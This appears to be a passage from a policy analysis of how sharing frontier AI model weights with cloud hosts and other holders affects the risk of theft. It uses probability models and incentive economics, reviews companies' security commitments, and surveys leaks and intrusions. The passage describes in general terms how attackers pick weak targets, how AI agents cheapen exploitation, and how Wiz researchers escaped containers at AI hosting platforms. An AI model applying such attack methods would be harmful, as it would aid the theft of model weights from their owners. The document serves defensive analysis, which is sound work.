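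The economist Hal Varian reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He studies systems whose reliability depends on the smallest effort any participant makes, where each participant chooses its own effort. If some participants find the effort harder than others, reliability falls as more join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Reliability doesn't change with the number of participants when they are identical, so the harm comes from the differences between them. By this reasoning, giving a copy to another large cloud company with defences like Amazon's should add less risk than putting the first copy in an ordinary customer's machine room.

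A developer can inspect a prospective partner and turn it down, which should make new holders more secure than average. But some holders get copies because they are large customers or governments with classified data, and neither fact is a good indicator of how well they guard the weights.

The separate-gamble and cheapest-holder calculations agree when nobody knows how much each holder would cost to rob. Suppose the attacker will spend up to 0.1 on the same scale of costs. Each holder then has a 10% chance of being within budget, and the chance that at least one is within budget is 34.4% with four holders and 41.0% with five, which matches the formula for separate gambles. The calculations differ once somebody knows the costs. A government deciding whether to permit more holders, without knowing who they will be, should expect each one to add some risk. A developer with good evidence that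 a particular candidate is harder to rob than the existing holders may reasonably conclude that it adds almost none, at least against an attacker that will take whichever model costs least to steal.

### When one breach exposes several holders

Both calculations treated the holders as unrelated, but many share suppliers, and some share a cloud provider. A single compromise could therefore expose several holders at once, which is called a common-cause breach. Attackers have broken into shared suppliers in other industries.

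The four holders in the earlier example, each with a 5% chance of theft a year, might all use one supplier that accounts for 4 of those 5 percentage points. In 4% of years, the supplier fails and all four lose their weights. In the other years, each holder has about a 1% chance of losing its weights through some fault of its own. Each holder's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one theft falls from 18.5% to about 7.9%. The expected number of models stolen stays at 0.20, with the thefts concentrated in fewer years. In a year with any theft, the attacker gets two and a half models on average, compared with just over one when the holders' risks are independent. The chance of losing all four rises from one in 160,000 to slightly more than one in 25.

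Whether the shared supplier is an improvement depends on how much damage each further theft adds. If a single theft does nearly all the damage, the shared supplier helps because it lowers the chance of any theft happening without raising any holder's own risk. If losing four models is about four times as bad as losing one, the average damage is the same, but the bad years are much worse.

A fifth holder that uses the same supplier raises the chance of at least one theft by only about one percentage point, from 7.9% to 8.9%. A fifth holder with its own suppliers and an unrelated 5% risk raises it by about 4.6 points. These figures assume that the shared supplier's own risk stays at 4%, which is unlikely, so they don't establish that newcomers should use the same suppliers as everyone else. Each holder that joins makes the supplier more valuable to attack, and a state that would not mount an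 OC5 operation against one developer might mount one against a company that could give it access to five. If the supplier's risk rose from 4% to 8% as a result, all five holders would become less safe.

Shared weaknesses can also help defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that where many attack paths run through the same point, one defensive measure there can close all of them. A chip maker can fix a flaw in its memory protection for every holder that installs the update, whereas flaws in five separately designed systems would need five fixes.

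The risks of theft from different holders can be related even without a common supplier, because attackers keep what they have learned. RAND notes that states routinely develop reusable capabilities, so one more attack costs much less than the first did in total. A tool built to defeat one holder's access controls may need only modest changes to work on another holder with similar controls. If so, a successful theft from the first holder makes theft from the second cheaper and more likely. The formula for separate gambles then overstates the chance of at least one theft and understates the chance of several.

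### What the weakest-link claim needs

Security economists distinguish between two situations that people tend to lump together as "weakest link" problems. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) describes a weakest-link game as one in which everyone suffers when the least protected participant fails, as a whole city floods when its levee is too low at one point. It contrasts this with a weakest-target game, in which the attacker compromises the least protected participant and leaves the rest unharmed.

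Frontier weights can fit either description, depending on whether the holders have the same model. When several companies hold copies of one developer's model, a theft from any of them exposes that developer's weights, so the developer faces a weakest-link game. When four developers each hold a different model, a theft directly harms only the developer that is robbed, so they face a weakest-target game. A poorly secured newcomer might even make the others safer, since an attacker that needs only one model would leave them alone. But a government trying to keep frontier AI from a rival state still faces a weakest-link game, because a theft from any of the developers would give the rival a frontier model.

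In the basic weakest-target game, the attacker always succeeds against the least protected participant. Grossklags and colleagues also study a version in which success depends on how well that participant is protected, so an attacker can fail against everyone if all participants invest fully in protection. That version seems closer to the case of model weights. The weakest holder in a strong group may still be hard to steal from, and the theft might cost the attacker more than the model is worth to them.

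The group is as vulnerable as its least protected member only if the holders' models are substitutes for one another, the attacker can tell which holders are weak, and one theft is enough. Each of these conditions fails in some realistic cases.

Another holder gives an attacker another target only if it has the model the attacker wants or one that would do nearly as well. An attacker weighs what a model is worth as well as what it costs to steal. Suppose one holder has a model worth $100 million to the attacker and would cost $20 million to rob, while another has a model worth $30 million and would cost $5 million to rob. The attacker does better with the first, even though the second costs less to rob. The on-premises copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the copy of o3 at Los Alamos may be easier or harder to reach than the newest Claude, but an attacker who wants the newest Claude will ignore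 them because they are no substitute for it. An unreleased model has very few holders and close substitutes, and adding a tenth holder of last year's model doesn't change the risk to the unreleased one.

**Attackers may not know which holders are weak.** Outsiders can see which companies host which models, but they can't easily tell whose staff would take a bribe. Research on ordinary cybercrime suggests that such ignorance protects people. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that criminals can't easily see which targets are worth the effort, and that this gets harder as those targets become rarer. Most people with poor security escape harm because finding them would take more effort than it is worth. In one of his examples, clues that make a criminal 90% sure of a good target when one person in 100 is worth attacking give less than a one in 1,000 chance when only one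 in 100,000 is.

That argument applies poorly to AI weights. Herley is writing about two billion internet users and criminals who have to make a profit, and he accepts that the stricter rule, under which defenders must block every attack, suits settings that need very high assurance. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly limits its case against weakest-link reasoning to attackers who target people en masse. Someone attacking a million accounts has to make money on average, and one careless user barely changes that average. A state seeking a frontier model has half a dozen possible targets, all publicly known, and could study each for a year. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* finds that tailored attacks are profitable when value is visible and concentrated in a few targets. Frontier weights clearly meet both conditions.

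Even so, a state's knowledge of the holders will be uneven. It may know a foreign company's internet-facing systems well but know little about its internal monitoring until it has broken in. The weakest-link claim is therefore more accurate for an attacker that has done long reconnaissance than for one that is just starting.

One theft is enough for a state that wants to study a model or use it for a year. A state that wants to keep up with the frontier needs each new version as it comes out, so it needs lasting access or repeated thefts. It may prefer a holder that gets every release early and rarely notices intruders to one that is easy to steal from once. An attacker might also want several models, because one is better at finding software flaws and another at chemistry. In that case, the second-weakest and third-weakest holders matter too, and the expected number of thefts is a better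 measure of the danger than the difficulty of the easiest theft.

### Limited attempts and alarms

The formula for separate gambles assumes at least one serious attempt on every holder. This is plausible for ordinary operations by a leading state. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, far more than the number of holders. But OC5 operations are rare, and a state might be able to spare only one for AI.

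How much a fifth holder raises the chance of theft then depends on how many times the attacker can try and how it chooses among the holders. The figures below are again illustrative.

| How the attacker proceeds | Four holders at 5% | Plus a fifth at 5% | Plus a fifth at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, on a holder chosen at random | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| One attempt, on the least protected holder | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
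| One attempt on every holder | 18.5% | 22.6% | 43.0% |
| One holder after another, weakest first, until an alarm ends the campaign | 9.0% | 9.3% | 33.2% |

If the attacker can make only one attempt, adding a fifth holder that is as well protected as the other four doesn't raise the chance of theft, because the attacker has one more target but no more attempts. A weaker fifth holder raises the chance sharply if the attacker can tell that it is weaker, and only moderately if the attacker can't.

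If the attacker chooses a holder at random, adding a very secure fifth holder lowers the chance of theft. If an attempt on that holder has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance falls from 5.0% to 4.2%, because one attempt in five now goes there. Decoys divert attackers in the same way, but the effect is modest. The Cloud Security Alliance calculates that if a fifth of an attacker's possible targets are fake, a random search needs an average of 1.25 tries to hit a real one instead of 1. Decoys are useful mainly because they force the attacker to check every target and reveal the attacker when it touches a fake one. A well-guarded holder would provide the same modest diversion, but only until the attacker learned to avoid it.

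If an attacker can make only a limited number of attempts, how much additional holders raise the chance of theft depends on why attempts fail. Suppose the attacker can make four attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. If attempts fail mostly through bad luck, such as an employee happening not to open a message, the chance of at least one success is 18.5% whether the attacker tries one holder four times or four holders once each. But if attempts fail mostly because of something lasting about the holder, such as an isolated network, four attempts on one holder are little more likely to succeed than one, and the attacker needs new holders to get new chances. The best defences are lasting ones, so additional holders probably matter most when the existing ones are very secure.

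The last row of the table adds alarms, assuming that each failed attempt has an even chance of alerting all the holders and that the attacker must give up once they are alerted. A fifth holder like the others then adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of theft, compared with four points without alarms, and even an unlimited number of such holders would not raise the total above about 9.5%. A weak holder is still dangerous, because the attacker goes there first and gets its best chance before any alarm. Good alarms therefore bring the separate-gamble calculation closer to the weakest-link claim, since the risk then depends much more on how secure the worst holder is than on how many holders there are.

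A 50% chance of a shared alarm may be too high an estimate. RAND reports that most operations by advanced persistent threats, the well-resourced groups that stay hidden inside a network, go on for years before anyone discovers them. A holder that does notice an intrusion must also work out what the intruder wanted and warn its competitors. Failed attempts by less careful attackers are easier to notice. Herley argues that attacks on millions of people alert defenders and attract rival criminals, and trying the same trick on every holder in the same week would have a similar effect to a lesser degree.

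Holders also cannot rely on learning from thefts that succeed. In Böhme and Moore's model, an organisation can rationally leave some weaknesses open at first, see which ones attackers use, and then fix those. At a moderate level of uncertainty about which attacks are cheapest, this approach earned a return of 52.8% on security spending, compared with 31.2% for choosing every defence at the start, although attacks occurred in 6.1% of rounds instead of 2.4%. In that example, each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can absorb many attacks while it learns. A holder of frontier weights might lose most of what it is guarding in the first theft, and might not find out that the theft happened.

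### When attempts become cheap

AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself, are making attempted thefts cheaper. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a research survey, cites work in which GPT-4 exploited publicly known flaws for a few dollars each, and notes that an attacker can run many such attempts in parallel. *Mako* (2026) describes a newer system that spent under five dollars for each practice website it broke into. Practice targets contain flaws planted for attackers to find, and a frontier developer's network is much harder to break into. These figures therefore give little indication of how often an attempt would succeed against a well-defended holder.

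Attackers used to have to choose between attacking many victims and tailoring an attack to each one, because tailoring took costly human labour (*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, 2025). *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that agents will weaken this trade-off, because an agent that gets into a system can read the documents there, identify what is valuable and adapt its next steps to that victim. If this is right, attackers' limited budgets will protect holders less than they did. An attacker that once had to pick one holder could try them all, which would move it from the first two rows of the table to the third, where every holder adds to the risk.

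When attempts take little effort, weak targets are also easier to find. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that AI pushes the effort of choosing targets towards zero, since software can examine thousands of configurations and rank them by how easy they look to exploit. A state could already study each of a handful of holders by hand, so the change should matter more for the hundreds of suppliers and contractors around them, which are too numerous for analysts to study closely. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that many organisations with outdated defences were safe only because nobody thought them worth the time, and that they lose this protection when an attack takes almost no time. It also predicts that AI will make attacks harder to trace, which would reduce the fear of retaliation that has held attackers back.

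More attackers can also take part now. The Cloud Security Alliance describes AI as raising the skill of the least capable attackers, so that each defender faces "more independent draws". This applies the separate-gamble formula to additional attackers instead of additional holders. But attackers who use the same few AI models will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so their attempts are hardly independent.

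Suppose that each automated attempt on a holder has an independent 0.1% chance of success. With fifty attempts on each holder, each has about a 5% chance of theft, and adding a fifth holder raises the chance of at least one theft by about four percentage points. With 223 attempts, each holder's chance is 20%, and the fifth adds about eight points, the most it can add when all five are equally vulnerable. With a thousand attempts, each holder's chance is 63%. The chance of at least one theft is then already 98.2% with four holders, and a fifth adds just over one point. So as attempts get cheaper and attackers make more of them, an additional holder at first adds more to the chance of theft and then adds less, because the attacker is likely to succeed against one of the other holders anyway.

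That example depends heavily on its assumption of pure luck. A thousand attempts that look for the same flaws will all fail against a holder that has fixed them, and they will be easy to notice. The outcome then depends on who finds a flaw first. In the Cloud Security Alliance model, the share of flaws that attackers discover before defenders equals the attackers' rate of discovery divided by the two sides' combined rate. If AI doubles both rates, the share stays the same, but if it triples only the attackers' rate, a share of one-half rises to three-quarters. Finding a flaw first helps a defender only if it can also repair the flaw in time, so holders that install fixes within days could stay ahead of attackers while those that need months fall behind.

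Some parts of a theft will not get much cheaper. Herley counts an attack as scalable only if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, which excludes attacks that require physical presence or a lot of work on each victim. AI can help choose which employee to approach and write the first message, but someone may still have to meet and pay that employee and get a drive out of the building. Against a holder with well-maintained software and an isolated network, the attacker would be left mainly with such methods and would still have to choose carefully where to use them.

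## How unequal is protection, and why do weak holders stay weak?

How much a new holder raises the risk of theft depends mostly on how well it guards its copy, which outsiders can't measure directly. They can look at what companies promise to do, what companies claim to have done, outside estimates, and the occasional independent review. Most of the public record consists of promises, which are weak evidence because a company may guard its weights better or worse than it promises.

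### What the companies promise

The most useful comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR found that twelve companies had published policies on severe AI risks, although twenty had agreed to write one. Eleven of these policies cover the security of weights. The exception is the policy from Naver, a South Korean company not known to hold frontier-class weights.

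The table covers the four frontier developers, the two big cloud companies that host their models, and Meta. Anthropic's entry comes from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. The other entries date from December 2025, and those companies may have revised their policies since.

| Company | Promise about weights | RAND level the company gives |
|---|---|---|
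| Anthropic | Maintain or improve its current protections, which aim to stop most attackers | None for its own plans; roughly SL4 as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended levels that rise with the model's abilities | SL2 to SL4 |
| OpenAI | Six kinds of security practice for models with "High" capability | None |
| Microsoft | For high-risk models, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | None |
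| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Protection against a motivated attacker that is not a state | None |
| Amazon | Encryption, access controls and monitoring for Amazon's own models | None |
| Meta | Access for a core team only, or a few experts for the most dangerous models | None |

Only Google DeepMind ties its own security to RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 once a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI. It says the whole field must adopt SL4 at that point. Other companies' numbered levels may not correspond to RAND's. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has four levels. The third is supposed to resist concerted, state-backed attempts at theft, which would require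 at least SL4 on RAND's scale.

The promises differ most in which attackers they cover. Microsoft includes insiders. Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. In May 2025, the company also excluded "sophisticated insiders", according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

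Anthropic reasoned that the standard is mainly meant to stop many people from getting an unguarded model that could help them make weapons. It thought a trick that defeats the model's safeguards was more likely than theft to give them that access, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. ailabwatch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety plans, doubts that the exception is so small. It argues that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to the many outsiders who could hack one of them. The exception matters more for a model with several hosts, because each host has its own staff working near the weights.

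Some promises have conditions that outsiders would find hard to check. Meta promises to prevent hacking of its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". OpenAI had not yet written its security standard for models with "Critical" capability, the highest level in its policy, but expected to do so before it had such a model. Microsoft also said that security for critical-risk models needed more work, though it expected to use tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave.

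The hosts' promises also don't clearly cover other companies' models. Amazon's commitment applies when "an Amazon model" becomes dangerous enough, and xAI's claim is about its own model information. Neither mentions the copies of Claude on their machines. Amazon does say the system underlying its AI servers provides confidential computing, which limits what a machine's operator can see. If this covers Bedrock, Amazon's engineers may have less access to other companies' weights than the Bedrock documentation suggests.

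In 2025, Anthropic's policy partly filled this gap by requiring the company to document how a model on a partner's machines would meet the ASL-3 standard. The current version is less specific about controls and instead makes one senior official responsible for reviewing major contracts, including deployment partnerships.

METR's list covers companies with their own safety policies, so it leaves out Los Alamos and most of the organisations that run Gemini on their premises. Any duty these holders have to protect the weights would come from a contract or government rules. Those can also make a holder careful, and Los Alamos, as a nuclear-weapons laboratory, presumably has strict rules already. But there is no published standard for comparing these holders with Anthropic or Google.

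### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It had also said that a future standard, ASL-4, would protect weights from state-level attackers, but had not specified how. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic now treats some protections, including SL4, as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI emphasises that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

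Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to improve its safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore keeps one list of what it will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second list includes SL4 for models that could replace the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

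Anthropic (2026) sets out its security goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October. It has a long list of improvements to make to its internal systems and aims to complete a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. Its reason is that security is about "the strength of the weakest link", by which it means the many small weaknesses inside one company. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own.

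Anthropic's timetable is tight by its own estimates. It thinks its models could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its recommendation to the industry at that point would be roughly SL4, but its main security target falls several months later and isn't tied to a RAND security level. Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time its models can automate research. That would be real progress, but Anthropic hasn't promised that it could then stop a state.

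Anthropic has also been unsure how far it can isolate its systems. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments and planned to run models in them soon, though it had given less attention to the physical security they would need. Because Anthropic wants to isolate its systems, its doubts are useful evidence that doing so is difficult, and full isolation would be harder still for a holder that thinks it less urgent.

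### How good is the protection in practice?

Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. xAI states that its security is sufficient to prevent theft by a motivated non-state attacker, and doesn't claim it could stop a state. These are self-assessments, and each company has an interest in sounding secure.

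The best-known outside estimate of the laboratories' security is one person's view from May 2025. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures, while some laboratories were "at a much lower security point". She co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry that works on SL5, so she had better contacts than most observers. But she did not say which laboratories were strong or weak, and the estimate is now more than a year old.

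If Thiergart was right, the differences between laboratories were large. By RAND's budget figures, a laboratory solidly at SL3 could withstand attackers with roughly a hundred times the budget of those SL2 should stop. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops. RAND's SL2 does not allow that, so some laboratories that seemed to be finishing SL2 may not have reached it.

ailabwatch instead rated what companies planned for much more powerful models, based on policies from before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. It judged that the plans amounted to SL3 or SL4 at best and that the companies would probably not follow them. It thought OpenAI's practices for "High" models sounded like SL2 or slightly better, and complained that OpenAI did not say which attackers they should stop. For Google DeepMind, it found no details that would make the recommended levels credible. This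 is a critic's reading of published documents, and it says little about what the companies' security teams were actually doing.

A company's published security commitments can also differ from its reputation. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2 for several dangerous abilities, yet Thiergart said most people regard Google as a leader in security. An attacker or regulator who ranked holders by their published policies could easily misidentify the weakest.

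Independent reviews have so far dealt with questions other than weight security. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) used some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case about the danger of models automating research. This is an encouraging sign that a reviewer with inside access will disagree with the company, but the case had little to do with whether someone could steal Claude's weights.

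thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The company also commissions a compliance review roughly every year, but this checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they work.

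Members of Congress have been asking for the missing facts. In April 2026, Senator Banks's office (2026) published a letter asking companies whether they believed they could robustly secure their weights against Chinese attackers, how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to weights, and how that number had changed. Truthful answers would help a great deal, since the number of people with access is one of the few measures comparable across holders. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that Amazon received similar questions, including one about how it vets staff with privileged access.

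Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent his own letters on 30 September 2026, asking AI companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, lists the recipients as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. None had responded when Reuters published the story. Amazon and Microsoft were not on the list, so even full replies would not cover two of the six organisations that hold recent frontier-class models.

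### Why a holder might choose to stay weak

A holder may be weak because it is new, because it is badly run, or because better security would cost it more than it expects to gain. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a simple version of the last problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, and the lowest wall determines how well the whole island is protected.

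With most shared goods, such as a village lighthouse, people are tempted to let others pay because one family's large donation can make up for another's small one. On Hirshleifer's island, a neighbour's tall wall can't make up for a low one, so an owner who builds too little floods their own land along with everyone else's. Each owner has a reason to build as high as the neighbours, but no higher. Hirshleifer therefore expected voluntary effort to come closer to what the group needs than it does with ordinary shared goods.

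In Varian's analysis of system reliability, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole group. Suppose a participant gains v if the system holds and pays c for each unit of effort, and that extra effort helps less and less. The participant keeps adding effort until another unit would raise the chance of success by less than c/v. The one with the lowest v/c stops first, and the others gain nothing by going further. That participant may have little to lose, or may find security unusually expensive.

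In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal asked when a company should pay for protection if another company's failure could hurt it anyway. Their example was an airline that screens its own luggage but also takes bags from other airlines. Their condition for investing in protection applies fairly directly to two holders of the same model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer and a cloud company each have a copy of a model's weights. Each copy has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year unless its holder spends $60 million on better security, which removes the risk. A theft from either would cost the developer $2 billion, the cloud company $300 million and everyone else $5 billion. A second theft would do no further damage, because the thief already has the file.

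- **The developer pays.** If the cloud company does nothing, the developer's spending cuts the chance of at least one theft from 19% to 10%. Nine per cent of $2 billion is $180 million, three times the cost. If the cloud company also pays, the developer's spending is worth $200 million.
- **The cloud company doesn't.** Even if the developer has secured its own copy, the cloud company would avoid only a 10% chance of losing $300 million. That is worth $30 million, half of what the security costs.

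The model therefore still has a 10% chance of being stolen, all of it through the cloud company. Securing that copy would be worth $730 million a year to everyone together, more than twelve times the cost. As in Varian's analysis, the holder with the lower ratio of loss to cost determines how safe the model is. Here that is the cloud company, whose ratio is 5, compared with about 33 for the developer.

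In general, let c be the cost of security and L the holder's own loss from a theft. Let p be the chance of a theft from its own copy if it doesn't invest, and q the chance that the other holder's lack of security leads to a theft. Investing pays if

c < pL, when the other holder has invested, and

c < p(1 − q)L, when it has not.

The second limit is lower because a holder that may suffer the loss anyway gains less by protecting its own copy. If the cost of protection falls between the two limits, each holder should invest only if the other does. Two identical holders could then end up with both investing or neither. In either case, each would be acting sensibly given the other's choice, even though both would be better off if both invested.

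This incentive to wait hardly matters when the risks are low. Suppose two holders would each lose $650 million and each have a 10% chance of theft. A measure that removed one holder's risk would be worth up to $58.5 million to it if the other stayed unprotected, and up to $65 million if the other bought the measure too. Few security measures would have a cost between those limits. If each chance were 60%, as it might be against a leading state, the limits would be $156 million and $390 million, so many more measures would be worth buying only if the other holder bought them too. This assumes that someone can sell a measure that would stop such a state, which RAND doubted in 2024. Other holders' weakness therefore hardly justifies neglecting defences against ordinary criminals, though it is a better reason to delay defences against the strongest attackers.

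The companies' commitments on ordinary security are mostly unconditional, but some of their more demanding commitments depend on what other developers do. Google DeepMind says that whether it adopts its own recommendations may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts similar ones. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall risk reduction if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for their safety. In a passage that ailabwatch quotes, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to remain more protective than that rival.

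Competition gives the companies another reason to wait. ailabwatch argues that SL5 would slow development, so a company that adopted it alone would fall behind. In the worked example, suppose the developer's $60 million of security also delays its next model, and it loses $150 million in sales to a rival. The total cost would be $210 million, more than the $180 million the security saves it when the cloud company does nothing. If the rival accepted the same delay, the developer would not lose those sales, and the security would be worth buying again. This competitive pressure is closer to Anthropic's stated worry than Kunreuther and Heal's condition is, because a slower company falls behind even if nobody tries to steal its weights.

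A company that promises to match others also needs a way to see what they are doing. According to ailabwatch, a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, even if it wants to, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions have been met. Companies therefore might not improve together even if all of them were willing to.

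### Whose loss is it?

Hirshleifer's island is a poor model of a cloud company that hosts someone else's weights. On the island, a landowner with a low wall loses their own crops. If a thief took Claude from Amazon's machines, Amazon could keep selling Claude, OpenAI's models and all its other services. It would lose some customers' trust and perhaps face a claim from Anthropic, but it would not lose its own research. Much of the damage would fall on Anthropic, on governments that wanted to keep the model from a rival state, and on anyone the thief later harmed with it.

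The developer can correct part of this. In the worked example, it would gain up to $200 million a year from better security at the cloud company, so it could pay the whole $60 million bill and still come out well ahead. It could also withhold a copy until the cloud company improved its defences. A weak host is therefore easier to strengthen than a weak rival developer, which has its own model and no reason to follow Anthropic's demands. Neither bargain includes the $5 billion loss to everyone else, so even a developer and host that cooperate perfectly may buy too little security for the rest of the world.

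The economic models also leave out the attacker's choices. Kunreuther and Heal treat the chances of loss as fixed, but a state that found the developer's copy well protected might put more effort into stealing the cloud company's. If this doubled the cloud company's risk to 20%, security would be worth $60 million to it, exactly what it costs. Strong protection at one holder can therefore give weak holders a reason to improve, because it diverts attackers to them, but only if they notice the change and have enough to lose.

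Developers, at least, arguably have plenty to lose already. They have spent enormous sums on their models, and a theft could reveal research they had hoped to keep from competitors. In the example, the developer invests in security even though it ignores the harm to every other victim. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned measures that goes beyond what a company would do just to satisfy a public promise. It includes requiring several people to approve access to weights, planting fake weights to catch intruders, and regularly searching its offices for listening devices.

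But the commercial loss varies with the thief. A criminal who published the weights would clearly damage the developer's sales. A foreign intelligence service that kept its copy secret and used it for research might not take any customers, and the developer might never learn of the theft. Banerjee argues that selling access to a stolen model is a poor business, which would make the commercial loss smaller still. The harm to the developer's country could be much larger, because the thief's government would have gained a model it could not have built in time.

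A manager who approves stronger security immediately sees slower work and later releases, but can't see the thefts it prevents. Companies can be willing to pay for protection against criminals and still underspend on protection against states. Protection against states costs the most, and more of the harm from such thefts falls on others. Thiergart's estimate that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3 fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the higher levels are very hard to build and the laboratories had not had time to reach them.

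## Where have leaks and intrusions actually come in?

If each additional holder gives attackers another way in, secrets should often leak through outside organisations that the owner trusted with them. We can't test this directly, because no one has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed frontier-class model. The indirect evidence comes from leaks of lesser models, intrusions into AI companies, and thefts of other secrets that many organisations share.

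We classify each case by whose defences failed. It is an owner failure if the secret escaped through the owner's own staff or systems. It is a partner failure if an outside organisation had a copy of the secret, or permission to use it, and lost control of it. It is a supplier failure if the attacker came in through a company whose software or services the victim used, but which was not supposed to have the secret.

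### Weights that got out

In February 2023, Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta never publicly identified the leaker, but it said that some people had tried to get around its approval process. The leaker was therefore most likely someone outside Meta whom it had allowed to download the weights, though it could also have been an employee. There is no sign that a state was involved.

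The source of the Mistral leak is clearer. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Within days, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. Mistral said it had distributed that older model quite openly.

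Both leaks probably wouldn't have happened without an outside recipient, as you would expect if additional holders add risk. But Meta and Mistral had sent files to people who had little reason to guard them, and Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later anyway. Amazon has much stronger commercial reasons to protect Claude than a researcher had to protect LLaMA.

A more relevant case is Fireworks AI, a company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts in early October 2026. For a limited number of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". The secrets were digital keys that let people or programs log in to other systems.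 A Chinese report, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

Criminals reached Fireworks again on 24 October, this time by attacking an outside cloud company that hosted its research machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They ran their own program on those machines, which exposed more customer data. Investigators attributed the earlier breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money.

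Claims Journal says the first breach exposed the incomplete models, but 杨 lists them without linking them to either breach, so it is somewhat uncertain which one exposed the weights. In both breaches, the customers lost control of their files through a company they had hired. A customer that counted Fireworks as one additional holder would also have missed the cloud company behind it.

These were probably not frontier models. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* describes Fireworks as a platform that gives clients access to open models, so the unfinished weights may well have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The case matters more as an example of how a breach at one host can expose many owners. Fireworks named the software companies Notion and Cursor among the customers it was helping, and Uber reported that the exposed data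 included the driving licences of nearly 7,900 people in just three US states.

Security researchers had already found this kind of weakness in AI hosts. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year-long project in which researchers from the security company Wiz broke into all three hosts they targeted, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, escaped from the containers (software partitions) meant to keep customers apart, and reached other customers' private models and data.

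This was a test rather than a theft, and the companies fixed the flaws. But unlike a list of known breaches, it includes the number of attempts. All three attempts succeeded, which suggests that weak separation between customers was common among AI hosts in 2024. This finding may not apply to Amazon's Bedrock, which was not one of the three hosts and keeps each developer's models in separate accounts.

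### Intrusions into AI companies

Most of the publicly known intrusions at leading developers did not reach model weights. In early 2023, for example, a hacker got into OpenAI's own internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

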